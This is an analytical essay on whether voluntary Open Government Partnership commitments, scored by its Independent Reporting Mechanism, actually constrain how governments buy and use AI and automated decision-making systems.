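# Can Voluntary Open-Government Commitments Constrain How States Use AI?

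## What are open-government commitments, and what would it mean for them to constrain a state?

Open-government commitments are governments' published promises to make some part of their work more transparent or more answerable to the public. The Open Government Partnership (OGP), founded in 2011, is a voluntary body of national and local governments and civil society groups. Its member governments draft commitments with these groups, commonly on budgets, public contracts, company ownership and the courts. Some have also made commitments about the software they use, including artificial intelligence.

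That software now helps decide many official matters. The OGP's guide, *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, lists eligibility for benefits, fraud detection and the allocation of resources among the uses, and police forces and immigration services use such systems too. Automated decision-making is the general term for using software, including AI, to make or support official decisions about people. A bad system can deny a family money that the state owes them or put an innocent person under suspicion, and they cannot turn to another government instead. Such systems are hard to limit because the state writes the limits for itself. The ministry that buys a fraud detector may also draft the guidance on fraud detectors, decide how much the public learns about them, and propose the exemptions. Courts, auditors and legislatures do push back, but often only after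 the system has done harm. An open-government commitment is an attempt to set limits earlier, through a public promise that outsiders helped to write.

### Soft law and the harder kinds

Such promises are soft law, meaning written commitments by or between states that create no legal duty and offer no remedy in court. The AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 are soft law, and so is every OGP plan.

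Unlike a voluntary commitment, a treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, has a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government that ratifies it and then ignores it has broken a legal obligation to the other parties, even if no court can enforce that obligation. A statute constrains a government more, because domestic courts apply it and the executive usually needs the legislature to repeal it. European Union law, for instance, requires human intervention in high-risk AI systems, including facial recognition and software that evaluates who may receive public benefits.

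An internal mandate is an order from the centre of government to its own agencies. Canada, for example, requires agencies that use automated decision-making to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of a system's risks to people, before they deploy the system. An official who skips the assessment has disobeyed an instruction, which can affect their career. But an outsider will usually find it hard to sue over the breach, and a later cabinet can cancel the order without a vote in parliament.

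Soft law has none of this and relies on publicity, reputation, and whoever follows up. In practice, hard and soft law overlap. The OGP's guide counts the Canadian requirement among OGP reforms, so a Canadian agency that publishes an assessment is doing what both a binding instruction and a voluntary commitment call for. It takes some work to find out which one led officials to publish it.

### How the Open Government Partnership works

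The idea goes back to a September 2010 speech to the United Nations General Assembly, in which US President Barack Obama asked other leaders to return in a year with specific commitments. Governments, civil society groups and donors discussed the design in early 2011. They set out to avoid binding treaties, uniform standards and an international bureaucracy, according to Berliner, Ingrams and Piotrowski's *Process effects of multistakeholder institutions* (2021).

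Obama and Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, launched the partnership in New York on 20 September 2011. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2011), the United States and Brazil led it in its first year, and the other six founders were Mexico, Norway, the United Kingdom, Indonesia, South Africa and the Philippines. Each of the eight brought a first action plan, and 38 more governments announced they would join. Nine civil society organisations sat with the eight governments on the steering committee.

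A country that wants to join must meet minimum standards on civil liberties, access to information, budget transparency and the disclosure of officials' assets. It must also endorse the *Open Government Declaration* (2011), whose signatories pledge "on a non-binding, voluntary basis" to publish more about what government does, involve the public in policy, uphold professional integrity and widen access to technology. They also say they do not aim to rank countries.

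A member government publishes its specific promises in an action plan, which usually covers two years. The government chooses the subjects, and each commitment names a problem, a proposed solution, a responsible agency, and milestones with dates. Berliner and colleagues found plans with as few as 4 commitments and as many as 75. The OGP asked that a plan stretch a country "beyond its current practice", and the Centre for Law and Democracy, a Canadian human rights group, observed that the OGP otherwise set only very basic substantive standards.

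The government drafts the plan with civil society, in a process the OGP calls co-creation. The *OGP Participation and Co-Creation Standards* (2025) set minimum requirements for each stage. Most of the work happens in a multistakeholder forum, a standing group of officials and civil society members that meets at least every six months. Before drafting starts, the forum (or the government, where no forum exists) must publish a timetable at least two weeks ahead and tell people how to take part. During drafting, it must collect proposals and report how it considered them. While agencies carry out the plan, it must hold at least two meetings a year to present results and hear comments.

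These duties require a government to listen and respond, but they do not require it to accept proposals. Ministers can still make the final decision. In New Zealand, for example, the Public Service Commission, which runs the country's membership, submits proposed commitments to Cabinet for approval.

The UK Cabinet Office's *Multi-Stakeholder Forum Readout* (2026), for example, records a February 2026 meeting at which 17 officials and 17 civil society members, with one chair from each side, reviewed a two-year plan that had ended a few weeks earlier. Both sides praised the drafting, which had produced only four commitments, but strong ones. The forum then did not meet between July 2024 and December 2025, most of the plan's life and about three times the gap that the standards allow. Civil society members often did the work unpaid, alongside their regular jobs.

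The evidence that co-creation produces better commitments is less settled than the OGP's handbook suggests. The handbook cites research on the first ten years of OGP data that links strong co-creation to more ambitious commitments, and continued collaboration to stronger results. *Pathways of Change*, a chapter in a 2022 book on the partnership, reports a regression on roughly a thousand commitments from 2011 to 2016. Commitments that government and civil society developed jointly did no better on completion or potential impact than the rest, while those with clear, measurable milestones did better on both. The two findings cover different years, and both are correlations, so neither shows what co-creation adds to a given commitment. The regression does suggest that precise wording matters at least as much as who helped develop the commitment.

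Once a plan is running, the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM), the OGP's assessment arm, publishes reports on the drafting process and on how each commitment turned out. A subcommittee of the steering committee, where civil society has as many seats as governments, decides whether a poor report has consequences. The consequences can include loss of membership, but they are for failures of process. A country comes up for review if it makes no progress on any of its commitments, so it can avoid review on that ground by keeping a few easy promises, even if it abandons the hard one.

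The steering committee loosened the cycle on 4 February 2026. *Updating OGPʼs Action Framework to be Future Ready and Fit-for-Purpose* (2026) makes the single commitment the basic unit and the two-year plan one of several ways to package commitments. National members may submit commitments one at a time and amend or drop them if the forum agrees, provided they take stock at least every two years. The OGP's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) add that a commitment must last between one and six years, that no more than 12 months may pass without an active one, and that local members keep their own rules. Some participants in the British forum worried about losing fixed deadlines, which had been stressful but had focused government's attention. The IRM has paused reviews of plans submitted after the change while it develops a new method, so the evidence on how commitments fare comes from the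 older cycle.

On 9 July 2026 the *OGP Data Dashboard* listed 73 countries and 143 local governments, with 479 action plans and 5,737 commitments. National governments made 5,058 of these, about 15 per plan, while local plans average fewer than five. The dashboard omits members that have yet to submit a plan and includes inactive ones, so it is a better measure of how much governments have promised than of who is still taking part. According to the *OGP Annual Report* (2026), 86% of member countries were implementing commitments in 2025. Only 159 of the 5,737 commitments fall under digital governance, which covers automated decision-making, online civic space and disinformation.

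### A ladder from promise to constraint

A government can fulfill an open-government commitment without changing any of the AI systems it runs. A commitment therefore constrains a state only if the government buys, deploys, alters or drops systems differently than it would have without the commitment. Six steps come before that change.

1. A government makes a promise.
2. Officials carry out the promised activity.
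3. The government publishes information.
4. Officials change their procedures.
5. The government alters or drops a system.
6. That change would not have happened anyway.

Scholars of voluntary initiatives use a similar test, which Berliner and colleagues summarise as three conditions: members must commit to more than they would have done anyway, they must follow through, and their actions must affect measurable outcomes. The ladder divides follow-through into more steps, because a promise about software can fail at several points. The question of what would have happened anyway comes last, when there is a change to explain. The IRM's reports do not address that question. The IRM judges early results by comparing how open a government was before the plan with how open it was at the end, which cannot show what caused the difference.

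Suppose a city of half a million people joins the OGP as a local member. Real cities have done something close to what follows. Amsterdam, New York and Nantes moved faster than their national governments to publicise their systems, partly through algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithmic or AI systems that public bodies use. The invented city's benefits office has three fraud tools: one that matches claimants' addresses against utility records, a risk score for housing claims that the city rents from a vendor, and an old spreadsheet of warning signs.

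The OGP's *Minimum Requirements* call for local members to hold at least one meeting with civil society while they draft. At that meeting, a tenants' association asks the city to publish how each tool works. The city's lawyers reduce this to a list of "AI tools used to detect fraud". The commitment already excludes the spreadsheet, and it may also exclude the address matcher, since nobody in the benefits office thinks of that as AI.

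An official sends out a questionnaire. She may change jobs before the replies come in, or the benefits office may never reply. Even if she finishes the list, the city may not publish it because the fraud team objects that doing so would help cheats. If the city overrules the team and publishes the name and supplier of each tool online, it has completed the commitment without changing how the risk score works.

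The commitment goes further only if the list changes how someone works. The city might make one official answerable for each entry, and that official might start asking the vendor for error rates before renewing a contract. Or nobody might touch the page until the next questionnaire. Even with better routines, the city might keep using the score. The tenants' association might read the list, ask about the score, and learn that it marks down people who move often. The city could then have the vendor remove that factor, let the contract lapse, or reply that the contract has three years to run.

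Suppose the contract lapses. If the city's auditor had told the office to drop the score before anyone drafted the commitment, the commitment constrained nothing. If the tenants learned of the score only from the list, and no audit, lawsuit or budget cut was on its way, the commitment did constrain the city. Many real cases would fall in between. For example, if the auditor would have told the office to drop the score two years later, the commitment ended its use two years sooner, which is a real but smaller effect.

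Not every case follows these steps in order. An office might scrap a tool before anything is published, to avoid having to list it. That would be constraint in the full sense, but almost no outsider would see it, so any count of documented cases is probably somewhat low. Evidence for the last step is indirect in any case. It consists of the dates of decisions, the reasons officials gave at the time, the other pressures on them, and what similar bodies did without having made a commitment.

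### What sceptics and defenders expect

Sceptics expect governments to promise what they already planned, because governments choose their own commitments and can easily leave out the painful ones. Berliner and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the OGP, grant that its commitments have often been narrow or superficial, or "would have been undertaken anyway". In an early analysis of IRM data, Global Integrity, an anti-corruption organisation based in Washington, counted 40% of commitments as new and 57% as repackaged. A repackaged commitment can still do some good, since a public deadline and an outside assessor may help get an existing project finished. But the starting presumption is that it does not constrain the government. Some people at the British forum also questioned how far the plan "documented action as opposed to driving action", while others credited it with outside scrutiny and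 higher standards.

Defenders can concede most of this. Berliner and colleagues argue that membership has effects through its procedures, even where governments keep few promises. The two-year cycle creates a regular demand for new ideas, gives mid-level officials and outside groups a standing they lacked, and introduces people who then go on working together. Their main case is Mexico, where formal collaboration broke down after corruption scandals and the illegal surveillance of civil society groups. Judged by promises kept, that was a failure. Yet reformers who had gained influence through the process later helped win major legislation outside it, and the collaboration restarted in 2019 under a new president.

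The paper acknowledges that such effects are hard to verify, and that the Mexican changes do not necessarily amount to a measurable shift in policy. If the benefits may arrive years later and outside the plan, defenders of the argument have to be able to name them. Otherwise, no record could count against it. The ladder can include such effects when someone names them. If a habit of disclosure begins with an action plan and, some years later, leads an agency to turn down a tool it would otherwise have bought, that is as much a constraint as a kept promise not to buy it.

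## How are the commitments scored, and what do the scores show?

Researchers at the IRM have rated several thousand commitments, and their ratings are the main evidence of what happened to those commitments. The researchers give each commitment three ratings a few months after the government submits its plan, based mostly on the text. After the plan ends, they add two more ratings based on what officials did.

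| Rating | What the researcher judges | Possible marks |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Whether the promise is specific enough to check | Yes, No |
| Open-government lens | Whether it would make a policy, institution or decision more transparent, participatory or accountable to the public | Yes, No |
| Potential for results | How much could change if officials did everything it promises | Unclear, Modest, Substantial |
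| Completion | How far officials carried out the promised activities | No Evidence Available, Not Started, Limited, Substantial, Complete |
| Early results | What had changed by the end of the plan | No Notable Results, Moderate, Significant |

"Substantial" is the highest mark for potential, while for completion it means that officials did much but not all of the work. The Open Government Partnership (OGP) also calls potential "ambition". According to its glossary entry *Ambition*, a commitment is ambitious if it would bring demonstrable improvements once a government fully carried it out.

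Completion is the most mechanical rating because the researcher only compares the promised activities with what officials did. The Open Government Partnership's companion entry, *Completion*, counts ratings of both Substantial and Complete as high completion.

Scoring early results takes more judgement. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Researcher Guidance* (2023), the researcher first checks whether the commitment, as carried out, related to transparency, participation or accountability. A government that builds schools without involving the public scores No Notable Results, even if many children benefit. The researcher then asks how deep the change went and whether it is likely to last. A Significant score requires a change that transformed business as usual, plus evidence, such as a binding law or a settled habit, that it will outlive the plan. Moderate covers the cases in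 between. For example, a defence ministry that consults civil society for the first time and acts on what it hears scores Moderate if the consultation isn't expected to happen again.

These rules let some changes on paper score well. For example, a government that passes a strong whistleblower law can earn a rating of Significant before any of the law's mechanisms exist. The rules also make some failures hard to see, since a commitment that made matters worse gets the same bottom mark as one that did nothing.

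The completion score measures whether officials carried out the promised activity. A good score for early results can mean a new publication, a changed procedure or, at best, a changed system, and readers have to open the written report to learn which. The last step from promise to constraint is showing that the change would not have happened anyway. The scoring guidance comes closest to addressing this with its example of an agency that keeps updating datasets because an older law requires it, which scores No Notable Results. But that example covers only practices that have not changed. A ministry that starts publishing something new can still score well, even if it had budgeted for the work before anyone drafted the commitment.

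Researchers rely on documents, interviews and correspondence, and they take comments on drafts before publication. For the Open Government Partnership's *IRM Results Report* on New Zealand's 2022–2024 plan, the IRM interviewed officials and asked 12 civil society groups and individuals for comments, but only five responded. When so few outsiders respond, officials supply many of the facts about their own performance.

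### Completion without results, and results without completion

The same New Zealand plan had eight commitments, and two of them came out of the process with nearly opposite ratings.

Commitment 1 aimed to help every public service agency adopt the Policy Community Engagement Tool. Officials had produced the tool, a guide to consulting communities, in 2021 under the previous plan. The Public Service Commission had planned to introduce a model standard for consultation and to make agencies report on their use of the tool. It dropped both measures without consulting civil society groups. The IRM rated completion Limited. Meanwhile, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published a broader second edition of the tool in October 2023, and officials formed a network of about 160 government staff to share experience. The commission told the IRM that 16 agencies had used the tool by 2024.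 The IRM rated early results Moderate.

That rating looks generous. Nobody requires agencies to use the tool or tracks how many do, and the figure of 16 came from the commission's comments on the draft report. The IRM called the evidence anecdotal. Its best case is Northland, which Cyclone Gabrielle hit in February 2023. Officials there used the tool, and the regional council reported that its recovery plan focused on the community, whereas earlier recovery plans had focused on rebuilding infrastructure. But the council published its account in September 2023, a month before the tool's second edition came out. The officials must have been using the 2021 edition, so much of the credit belongs to an earlier action plan.

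In Commitment 7, the Ministry of Justice promised to strengthen scrutiny of secrecy clauses, which are provisions in new bills that exempt some government information from the Official Information Act 1982. The ministry reviewed its processes, published the nine submissions it received, and wrote to senior policy officials encouraging them to discuss such proposals with the ministry and the Ombudsman. It met every milestone, so the IRM rated the commitment Complete, but the IRM rated its early results No Notable Results. The Environment and Conservation Organisations of New Zealand, a network of environmental groups, had seen no improvement in the bills it followed. Civil society groups wanted procedures that agencies would have to follow, but the ministry had given agencies advice instead.

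The commitment began as a stronger proposal from civil society. In the final plan, the government adopted two civil society proposals and made two others less ambitious, one on secrecy clauses and one on the government's use of algorithms. A ministry can complete a commitment to review and advise even if no bill changes.

Across the whole plan, two commitments scored well on both completion and results, and three scored well on neither. The secrecy review was the only one with high completion and no results. The engagement tool and a reform of procurement notices had Moderate results despite Limited completion. No commitment achieved Significant results.

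### How the scales have changed

The rating scales have changed several times, so comparisons across years have to allow for this. Weak early plans prompted the first change. *OGP Vital Signs* (Falla Lopez 2021), a review of ten years of data by the OGP's own staff, reports that more than half of the commitments in the first round would have had minimal effect even if governments had carried them out. Many promised cosmetic upgrades or new websites, and governments had finished some commitments before the plan began. The steering committee responded by asking the IRM to measure ambition. The IRM called this measure "potential impact" and rated it none, minor, moderate or transformative.

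In 2014 the IRM also began awarding stars. To earn one, a commitment had to be specific, relevant to open government, at least substantially complete, and of at least moderate potential impact. A year later the IRM began requiring transformative potential impact, and Falla Lopez suspects that this made researchers give that rating more sparingly.

At first the IRM assessed plans only at the one-year mark. It later introduced end-of-term reports, in which it reassessed completion and added the question "Did it open government?", scored on a five-point scale from "worsened" to "outstanding". For plans from 2020 onwards, "potential for results" replaced "potential impact". In August 2023 the "early results" rating replaced "Did it open government?" for every commitment whose implementation began in 2021 or later.

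The 2023 change made the rating looser in one respect. Researchers used to count only changes in openness, but they can now also count progress toward a commitment's policy goal, including unplanned results. A government that drafts a climate law through real public participation can earn a rating of Significant for the law itself. The dashboard still describes such commitments as having made government "significantly more open".

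In another respect the rating became much stricter. OGP analysts used to count both Major and Outstanding as strong results, and Major meant an important step forward of limited scope. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Early Results*, they now count only Significant. The guidance defines Significant as transforming business as usual, which is how the IRM used to define Outstanding. Only about 1% of commitments were rated Outstanding in the last round that Falla Lopez examined. New Zealand's four commitments with Moderate results therefore don't count as strong results, though some of them might have under the old scale.

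### The totals, and why they cannot be multiplied

According to the Open Government Partnership's dashboard on 9 July 2026, the IRM had rated 43% of 4,646 commitments as ambitious and 57% of 4,252 as substantially or fully complete. It had also found that 15% of 3,377 made government significantly more open.

These percentages describe different sets of commitments, so multiplying them, which gives under 4%, does not show what share were ambitious, completed and effective. Researchers rate potential soon after a government submits its plan and the other measures only after the plan ends, and they did not rate every older commitment on every scale. The ratings also depend on each other in ways the totals do not show. If the IRM had rated the same 100 commitments on both scales and found 43 ambitious and 57 complete, anywhere from none to 43 could be both. Multiplying would put the overlap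 at about 25, because it assumes that governments finish ambitious commitments exactly as often as the others.

The dashboard's headline figures leave out the overlap, but it can be counted from the database described in the Open Government Partnership (OGP)'s *Open Data*, which holds the ratings of individual commitments. The closest published figure comes from Global Integrity, which found that 21% of commitments in early data from the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) were relevant, potentially high-impact and implemented. A reasonable guess for the whole record is therefore between a fifth and a quarter, though the scales have changed since that count. The early data were also rough. In the first release, announced in the OGP's *OGP's Independent Reporting Mechanism releases a beta version of data*, the ratings of 958 commitments came straight from draft reports that the IRM had put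 out for public comment.

An older copy of the dashboard, which the Open Government Partnership last updated on 30 June 2024, shows different results. The counts in brackets are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 40% of 4,615 (about 1,850) | 43% of 4,646 (about 2,000) |
| Substantially or fully complete | 60% of 3,055 (about 1,830) | 57% of 4,252 (about 2,420) |
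| Made government significantly more open | 23% of 2,537 (about 580) | 15% of 3,377 (about 510) |

The share of commitments with strong early results fell by a third in two years. More oddly, their number fell by about 70 while the number of rated commitments rose by 840. Rounding can shift either count by fewer than 20, too little to explain the drop.

The stricter 2023 scale explains part of the lower percentage. As plans that began in 2021 or later ended, their commitments entered the data under a rule that few could satisfy. But new commitments that fall short of Significant cannot reduce the earlier count of 580, so the OGP must also have removed or re-rated some older commitments.

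Other dashboard figures suggest the same conclusion. The number of national commitments rose only from 5,052 to 5,058 between the two dates, even though governments kept filing plans. The number of countries fell from 75 to 73. Between May 2025 and July 2026, the number of commitments with an ambition rating fell by 110.

The number of commitments with an early results rating rose by 807 between June 2024 and May 2025, while the number with a completion rating rose by only 252, although new IRM reports normally add both ratings at once. The most likely explanation is that the OGP filled in early results for older commitments, perhaps by entering the lowest mark where researchers had singled out nothing to report. If the number of strong results had stayed at 580, the larger total alone would have cut their share from 23% to 17%.

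The current 15% mixes two standards, so the fall to that figure doesn't show that governments became worse at delivering. It will probably keep falling as commitments under the newer standard accumulate. For the older plans, Falla Lopez's figure of about one commitment in five is the better guide, and it held steady from year to year.

### Do governments keep promises because the promises are shallow?

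Governments finish more than half of their commitments, although the OGP cannot punish them for breaking any particular one. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, a 1996 paper by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, gives a reason to doubt that this is good news for soft law. The paper responded to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states mostly comply with treaties, even where enforcement is weak. It pointed out that states choose which treaties to make. Where enforcement is weak, they can agree to terms that require little more than they would have done anyway, and then comply.

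Downs and his colleagues defined the depth of cooperation as the difference between what an agreement requires of a state and what the state would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by breaking it. A government keeps a promise when the penalty it expects for breaking it is at least as large as the gain, so a small penalty can enforce only shallow promises. For an OGP commitment, the penalty is a critical report, some bad publicity and annoyed partners in civil society.

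If this is right, we would expect governments to make mostly shallow promises and to break the deeper ones more often. We can roughly test both predictions with OGP data, using the IRM's ambition rating as a proxy for depth.

The ambition ratings fit the idea that most commitments are shallow. Falla Lopez found that only about 7% had transformative potential. The share with at least moderate potential fell from 55% in 2015–2016 to 41% in the latest plans, though the decline was not statistically significant. In the Open Government Partnership's *Beyond the Basics*, the head of the IRM reported that 5% of the first 1,800 commitments had earned a star, or about 100 significant reforms in five years.

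Vossler and Foti (2018), in *When More Is More*, attributed the shortage of stars mostly to how governments wrote their commitments. They followed 47 plans from 2014 to 2016 through their second year, which earlier IRM studies had mostly left out. In that year, the share of fully complete commitments doubled from 15% to 31%, and the share at least substantially complete rose from 45% to 63%, but the starred share rose only from 5% to 7%. Only 87 of the 792 commitments were specific, relevant and potentially transformative, so the starred share could not have exceeded 11% even if governments had completed every commitment.

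The evidence that governments break deeper commitments more often is much weaker. Vossler and Foti report that governments at least substantially completed 48% of transformative commitments, against 54% of the rest. These figures are hard to trust, because no average of the two can produce the 63% the paper gives for all commitments. The starred share suggests no such gap. If 7% of the 792 commitments earned stars, governments at least substantially completed roughly 55 of the 87 well-designed ones, or about 63%, the same as the overall rate.

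Falla Lopez looked for the same pattern in 174 plans from 74 countries, submitted between 2014 and 2019. After allowing for region, wealth and several other factors, Falla Lopez found no statistically significant link between a plan's ambition and its completion. The estimated link was slightly positive when counting commitments that were at least substantially complete and slightly negative when counting only those that were fully complete. Falla Lopez also checked whether governments had lowered their ambitions in order to finish more, but completion had not risen as ambition fell.

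Ambition is a poor measure of depth, so I am not persuaded that the shallow-promise argument is simply wrong about the OGP.

 

The IRM judges ambition against conditions when the plan begins, whereas depth is measured against what the government would have done without the promise. A government can therefore put a reform it has already decided on in its action plan, earn a high mark for ambition if the reform is major, and carry it out, even though the promise had no depth. This would also explain why ambition was the strongest predictor of early results in Falla Lopez's analysis, where a plan containing only ambitious commitments had 33% more strong results than a plan with none.

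New Zealand's record fits this account. Its governments fully or substantially completed all the commitments in their first two plans, 75% in the third and 38% in the fourth. The Public Service Commission told the IRM that the earlier plans did better because they had stayed closer to government priorities and kept ministers' backing throughout. A new coalition with different priorities took office after the November 2023 election, halfway through the fourth plan. Only two commitments in that plan had Substantial potential, and both ended with Limited completion. One was the engagement tool. The other would have made companies' beneficial owners, the people who really own or control them, more transparent, but the new cabinet decided against a public register. The three commitments that officials completed all had Modest potential.

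Eight commitments in one country are a small sample, and across Falla Lopez's 174 plans, neither elections nor changes of government predicted completion. A more direct test would compare completion rates for new commitments and the repackaged ones Global Integrity counted. If governments finish repackaged commitments far more often, the overall completion rate mostly measures what they already intended to do.

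### What would have happened anyway

The IRM tracks a commitment only for the length of the plan, so it misses slow reforms. Nigeria, for example, promised a register of beneficial owners in its 2017–2019 plan, made little legislative progress before the plan ended, and established a legal framework in 2020. Falla Lopez concludes that the ratings significantly undercount results. The IRM also misses cases where a later government reverses a reform. Falla Lopez expects these to be far fewer than the late successes, but gives no figures.

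Countries are also hard to compare, because researchers judge each commitment against the local starting point. In Falla Lopez's analysis, more corrupt countries had higher rates of ambition, presumably because the same reform is a bigger step from a lower base.

The hardest problem is that the ratings have no control group. The IRM assesses reforms in action plans but not similar reforms that governments pursued outside them. The nearest thing to a comparison is an OGP study, cited by Falla Lopez, of pledges that governments made at the 2016 Anti-Corruption Summit in London. It found similar completion rates for the summit's pledges and for those that governments also wrote into their action plans. If that holds more widely, the drafting, the forum and the IRM's reports do little to get a promise finished. But this is one comparison on one subject, and governments may have put their harder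 pledges into their plans.

Falla Lopez also compared OGP members with other countries, using ratings by outside organisations. Since 2011, members had improved more on beneficial ownership, budget transparency and open contracting, whether or not they had made commitments on those subjects. Membership might encourage openness in general, as the OGP's defenders argue. It is at least as likely that governments already inclined to reform are the ones that join, since joining is voluntary and requires a country to meet minimum standards of openness.

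Among OGP members, countries with strong OGP records on budget transparency improved more over time, as one would expect if commitments had an effect. But in open contracting, Falla Lopez found no relationship between a country's OGP record and its improvement.

The IRM might also influence governments through its recommendations. Falla Lopez examined 67 plans from 2017 to 2019 and found that members took up about half of the IRM's key recommendations. Plans that followed all of them were on average 26% more ambitious than plans that followed none. But Falla Lopez calls a causal link "plausible but unlikely" and thinks it is more probable that committed governments with more staff both follow the advice and write better plans.

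Outside evaluators have used methods better suited to tracing causes. Oxford Policy Management's *Promoting transparent, inclusive and accountable governance* describes a consultancy's evaluation of the OGP, which ran from May 2019 to January 2022 and was funded by the British government, the Hewlett Foundation and the Open Society Foundation. The evaluators studied five countries (Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Ukraine) and two local governments. In some cases they used contribution tracing, which starts from a change that has happened and tests the evidence that a particular actor helped to bring it about. They concluded, among other things, that the OGP's support had gone mainly into drafting plans, with less attention to carrying them out.

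This approach comes closer to the last step of the ladder than any IRM rating does. But the evaluators were not fully detached, because they attended OGP staff meetings and advised the staff as the work went on. They also focused on contracting, company ownership and civic engagement rather than government software.

About one in six members included a digital governance reform in their 2019 and 2020 plans. Digital governance was the only OGP priority area that Falla Lopez left out when comparing ambition and results, because the IRM had rated too few such commitments to support a conclusion.

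## What have governments promised about their own use of AI?

Governments have made few promises about AI, but the number is growing quickly. The Open Government Partnership counted 27 commitments on digital governance in an early edition of its *Digital Governance Fact Sheet*, which covers plans up to 2020. In the 2023 edition it counted 62, from 28 countries and four local governments, and more than a third of active national plans included one. By July 2026 its dashboard listed 159.

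That is still less than 3% of all commitments. Of the nine policy areas on the dashboard, only company ownership has fewer, with 87. Governments have made 822 commitments on public services and 804 on budgets.

Even fewer commitments concern AI, because the category also covers other subjects, such as Croatia's 2022 promise to train officials in data protection. The dashboard gives only a total for the whole category, so the share about AI has to come from a smaller list. In 2023 the Open Government Partnership (OGP) launched the Open Gov Challenge, a campaign asking members for ambitious commitments in ten policy areas. In July 2026 the OGP's *Challenge Areas & Commitments* listed 181 of them. OGP staff had placed ten under digital governance, and six of those concern governments' own use of AI or algorithms. The six come from Italy, Colombia, Scotland, Buenos Aires, the Valencian Community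 in Spain, and Austin, Texas.

If six in ten of the 159 commitments also concerned AI, that would be about 95 commitments, under 2% of everything governments have promised. This estimate is based on only ten commitments and is probably too high, because the Challenge steers governments towards AI.

France made one of the earlier AI commitments in 2018, followed by the Netherlands and Spain in 2020 and Uruguay in 2022. *Australia's third Open Government Partnership National Action Plan 2024–2025* put transparency in automated decision-making and responsible use of AI first among its eight commitments.

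Some governments have promised to use more AI. France set up a lab to help agencies adopt it, and the lab chose 21 projects in 2019 and 2020, including one to analyse nuclear safety inspections. Under the Challenge, Costa Rica's comptroller promised an AI platform for monitoring public works, and Machakos County in Kenya promised an AI budget service that residents can reach through WhatsApp. Such projects may well make government more open, but they add AI systems without limiting existing ones.

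### What the OGP asks for

In its Challenge prompt on digital governance, the Open Government Partnership asks members to strengthen transparency and public oversight of AI and data protection. It suggests registers of algorithms, human rights impact assessments, complaint channels, independent oversight agencies, public participation, and measures against online discrimination.

*Digital Governance*, a chapter of the Open Government Partnership's (OGP) guide for reformers, recommends that governments notify people when software helps decide their case and let them challenge the decision. It also recommends regular independent audits, and purchasing guidelines that make agencies assess an AI system's risks before they buy it. The chapter grades many reforms by difficulty and puts both registers and purchasing guidelines in the middle grade, so by the OGP's estimate, a government that can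 build a register can also write rules for buying AI.

### What governments offer

Most AI commitments use one of a handful of instruments. The table gives an example of each, as the OGP summarises it.

| Instrument | Government | Promise | What the summary leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of tools | Austin | Assess AI tools it may buy or use for bias and for ways to reduce it | Whether a bad assessment stops the purchase |
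| Register | Valencian Community | List the government's algorithms and AI systems in plain language, in both official languages | Whether anyone reconsiders a listed system |
| Impact assessment | Netherlands | Develop an assessment of algorithms' effects on human rights | Whether agencies must use it |
| Complaint route | Austin | Let staff and residents report errors, bias and abuse | Whether a person can get a decision reversed |
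| Public dialogue | Italy | Hold national dialogues with civil society on bias in the state's AI | Whether officials must act on what they hear |
| Oversight body | Uruguay | Create an AI observatory | Whether it can inspect or stop a system |
| Guidance | Buenos Aires | Write a guide on algorithmic transparency and train staff | Whether staff must follow it |

Austin's commitment is the broadest. The United States has no federal AI law, and the city set out to write its own framework with residents. *Artificial Intelligence and Open Government* (Rodas Gaiter, Meder and colleagues, 2025), a paper by local officials including one from Austin, adds that the framework will include procedures for investigating and resolving problems that people report. That makes it the only one of the six Challenge commitments on AI with a clear path from a complaint about a tool to a decision about it. But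 nothing in the published summaries requires the city to reject a tool that performs badly.

The Dutch commitment has produced more so far. In 2021 the government published the assessment it had promised, a set of questions to help policymakers decide whether to develop an algorithm. It also opened an online register, which listed 109 algorithms by April 2023. The assessment is well timed because it comes before anyone has spent money on a system, but the OGP says only that policymakers can use it, not that they must. Canadian agencies, by contrast, have to complete an assessment with similar questions.

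The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, the lowest score on any of its measures. In most countries, a government that promises a register of its AI systems is therefore going beyond what the law requires, although agencies may still leave many systems out.

*Building Accountable Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which the Open Government Partnership wrote for the India AI Impact Summit, cites Uruguay as having established a public oversight body for government AI. Uruguay's 2022 commitment promised less. It describes an observatory that would host exchanges between different groups, make recommendations and publish examples of how government uses AI. A body with only those tasks can embarrass an agency but has no power to make it answer questions.

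Several newer promises concern who will write the rules. Colombia promised to work with companies, academics and civil society to design a governance model for AI, including a division of responsibilities, by the end of 2025. Nigeria promised a coordination body for its digital transformation, and Kenya promised a framework for emerging technology with a focus on AI. These promises could lead to real limits later, but a government can keep them in full without deciding anything about a particular system.

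### How the promises score

The IRM has rated few of these commitments, and the results in the two fact sheets conflict. In the earlier fact sheet, 29% of digital governance commitments had strong early results, compared with 21% of all commitments, and the two groups were similar in ambition and completion. OGP staff concluded that many of the digital ones had been highly effective. But governments had made only 27 such commitments by then, so 29% is at most eight.

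By 2023, the IRM had rated 35% of digital governance commitments as ambitious, compared with 48% of all commitments. But governments had completed 74% of their digital governance commitments, compared with 61% of all commitments. The two groups differed by only five percentage points on early results.

That looks like the pattern political scientists warn about, in which governments keep promises because the promises require little. The Open Government Partnership's *Ambitions and Realities in OGP Commitments*, an older statistical analysis, found that governments were less likely to complete commitments with higher potential impact, but Falla Lopez later found no such link across 174 plans. The digital figures are too weak to settle the matter. The IRM had rated fewer than 50 digital governance commitments. With 49, chance alone would produce a 13-point gap on either measure about one time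 in 15, and with fewer, more often. The figures also cover all digital governance commitments, so some of the completed promises may have had nothing to do with AI.

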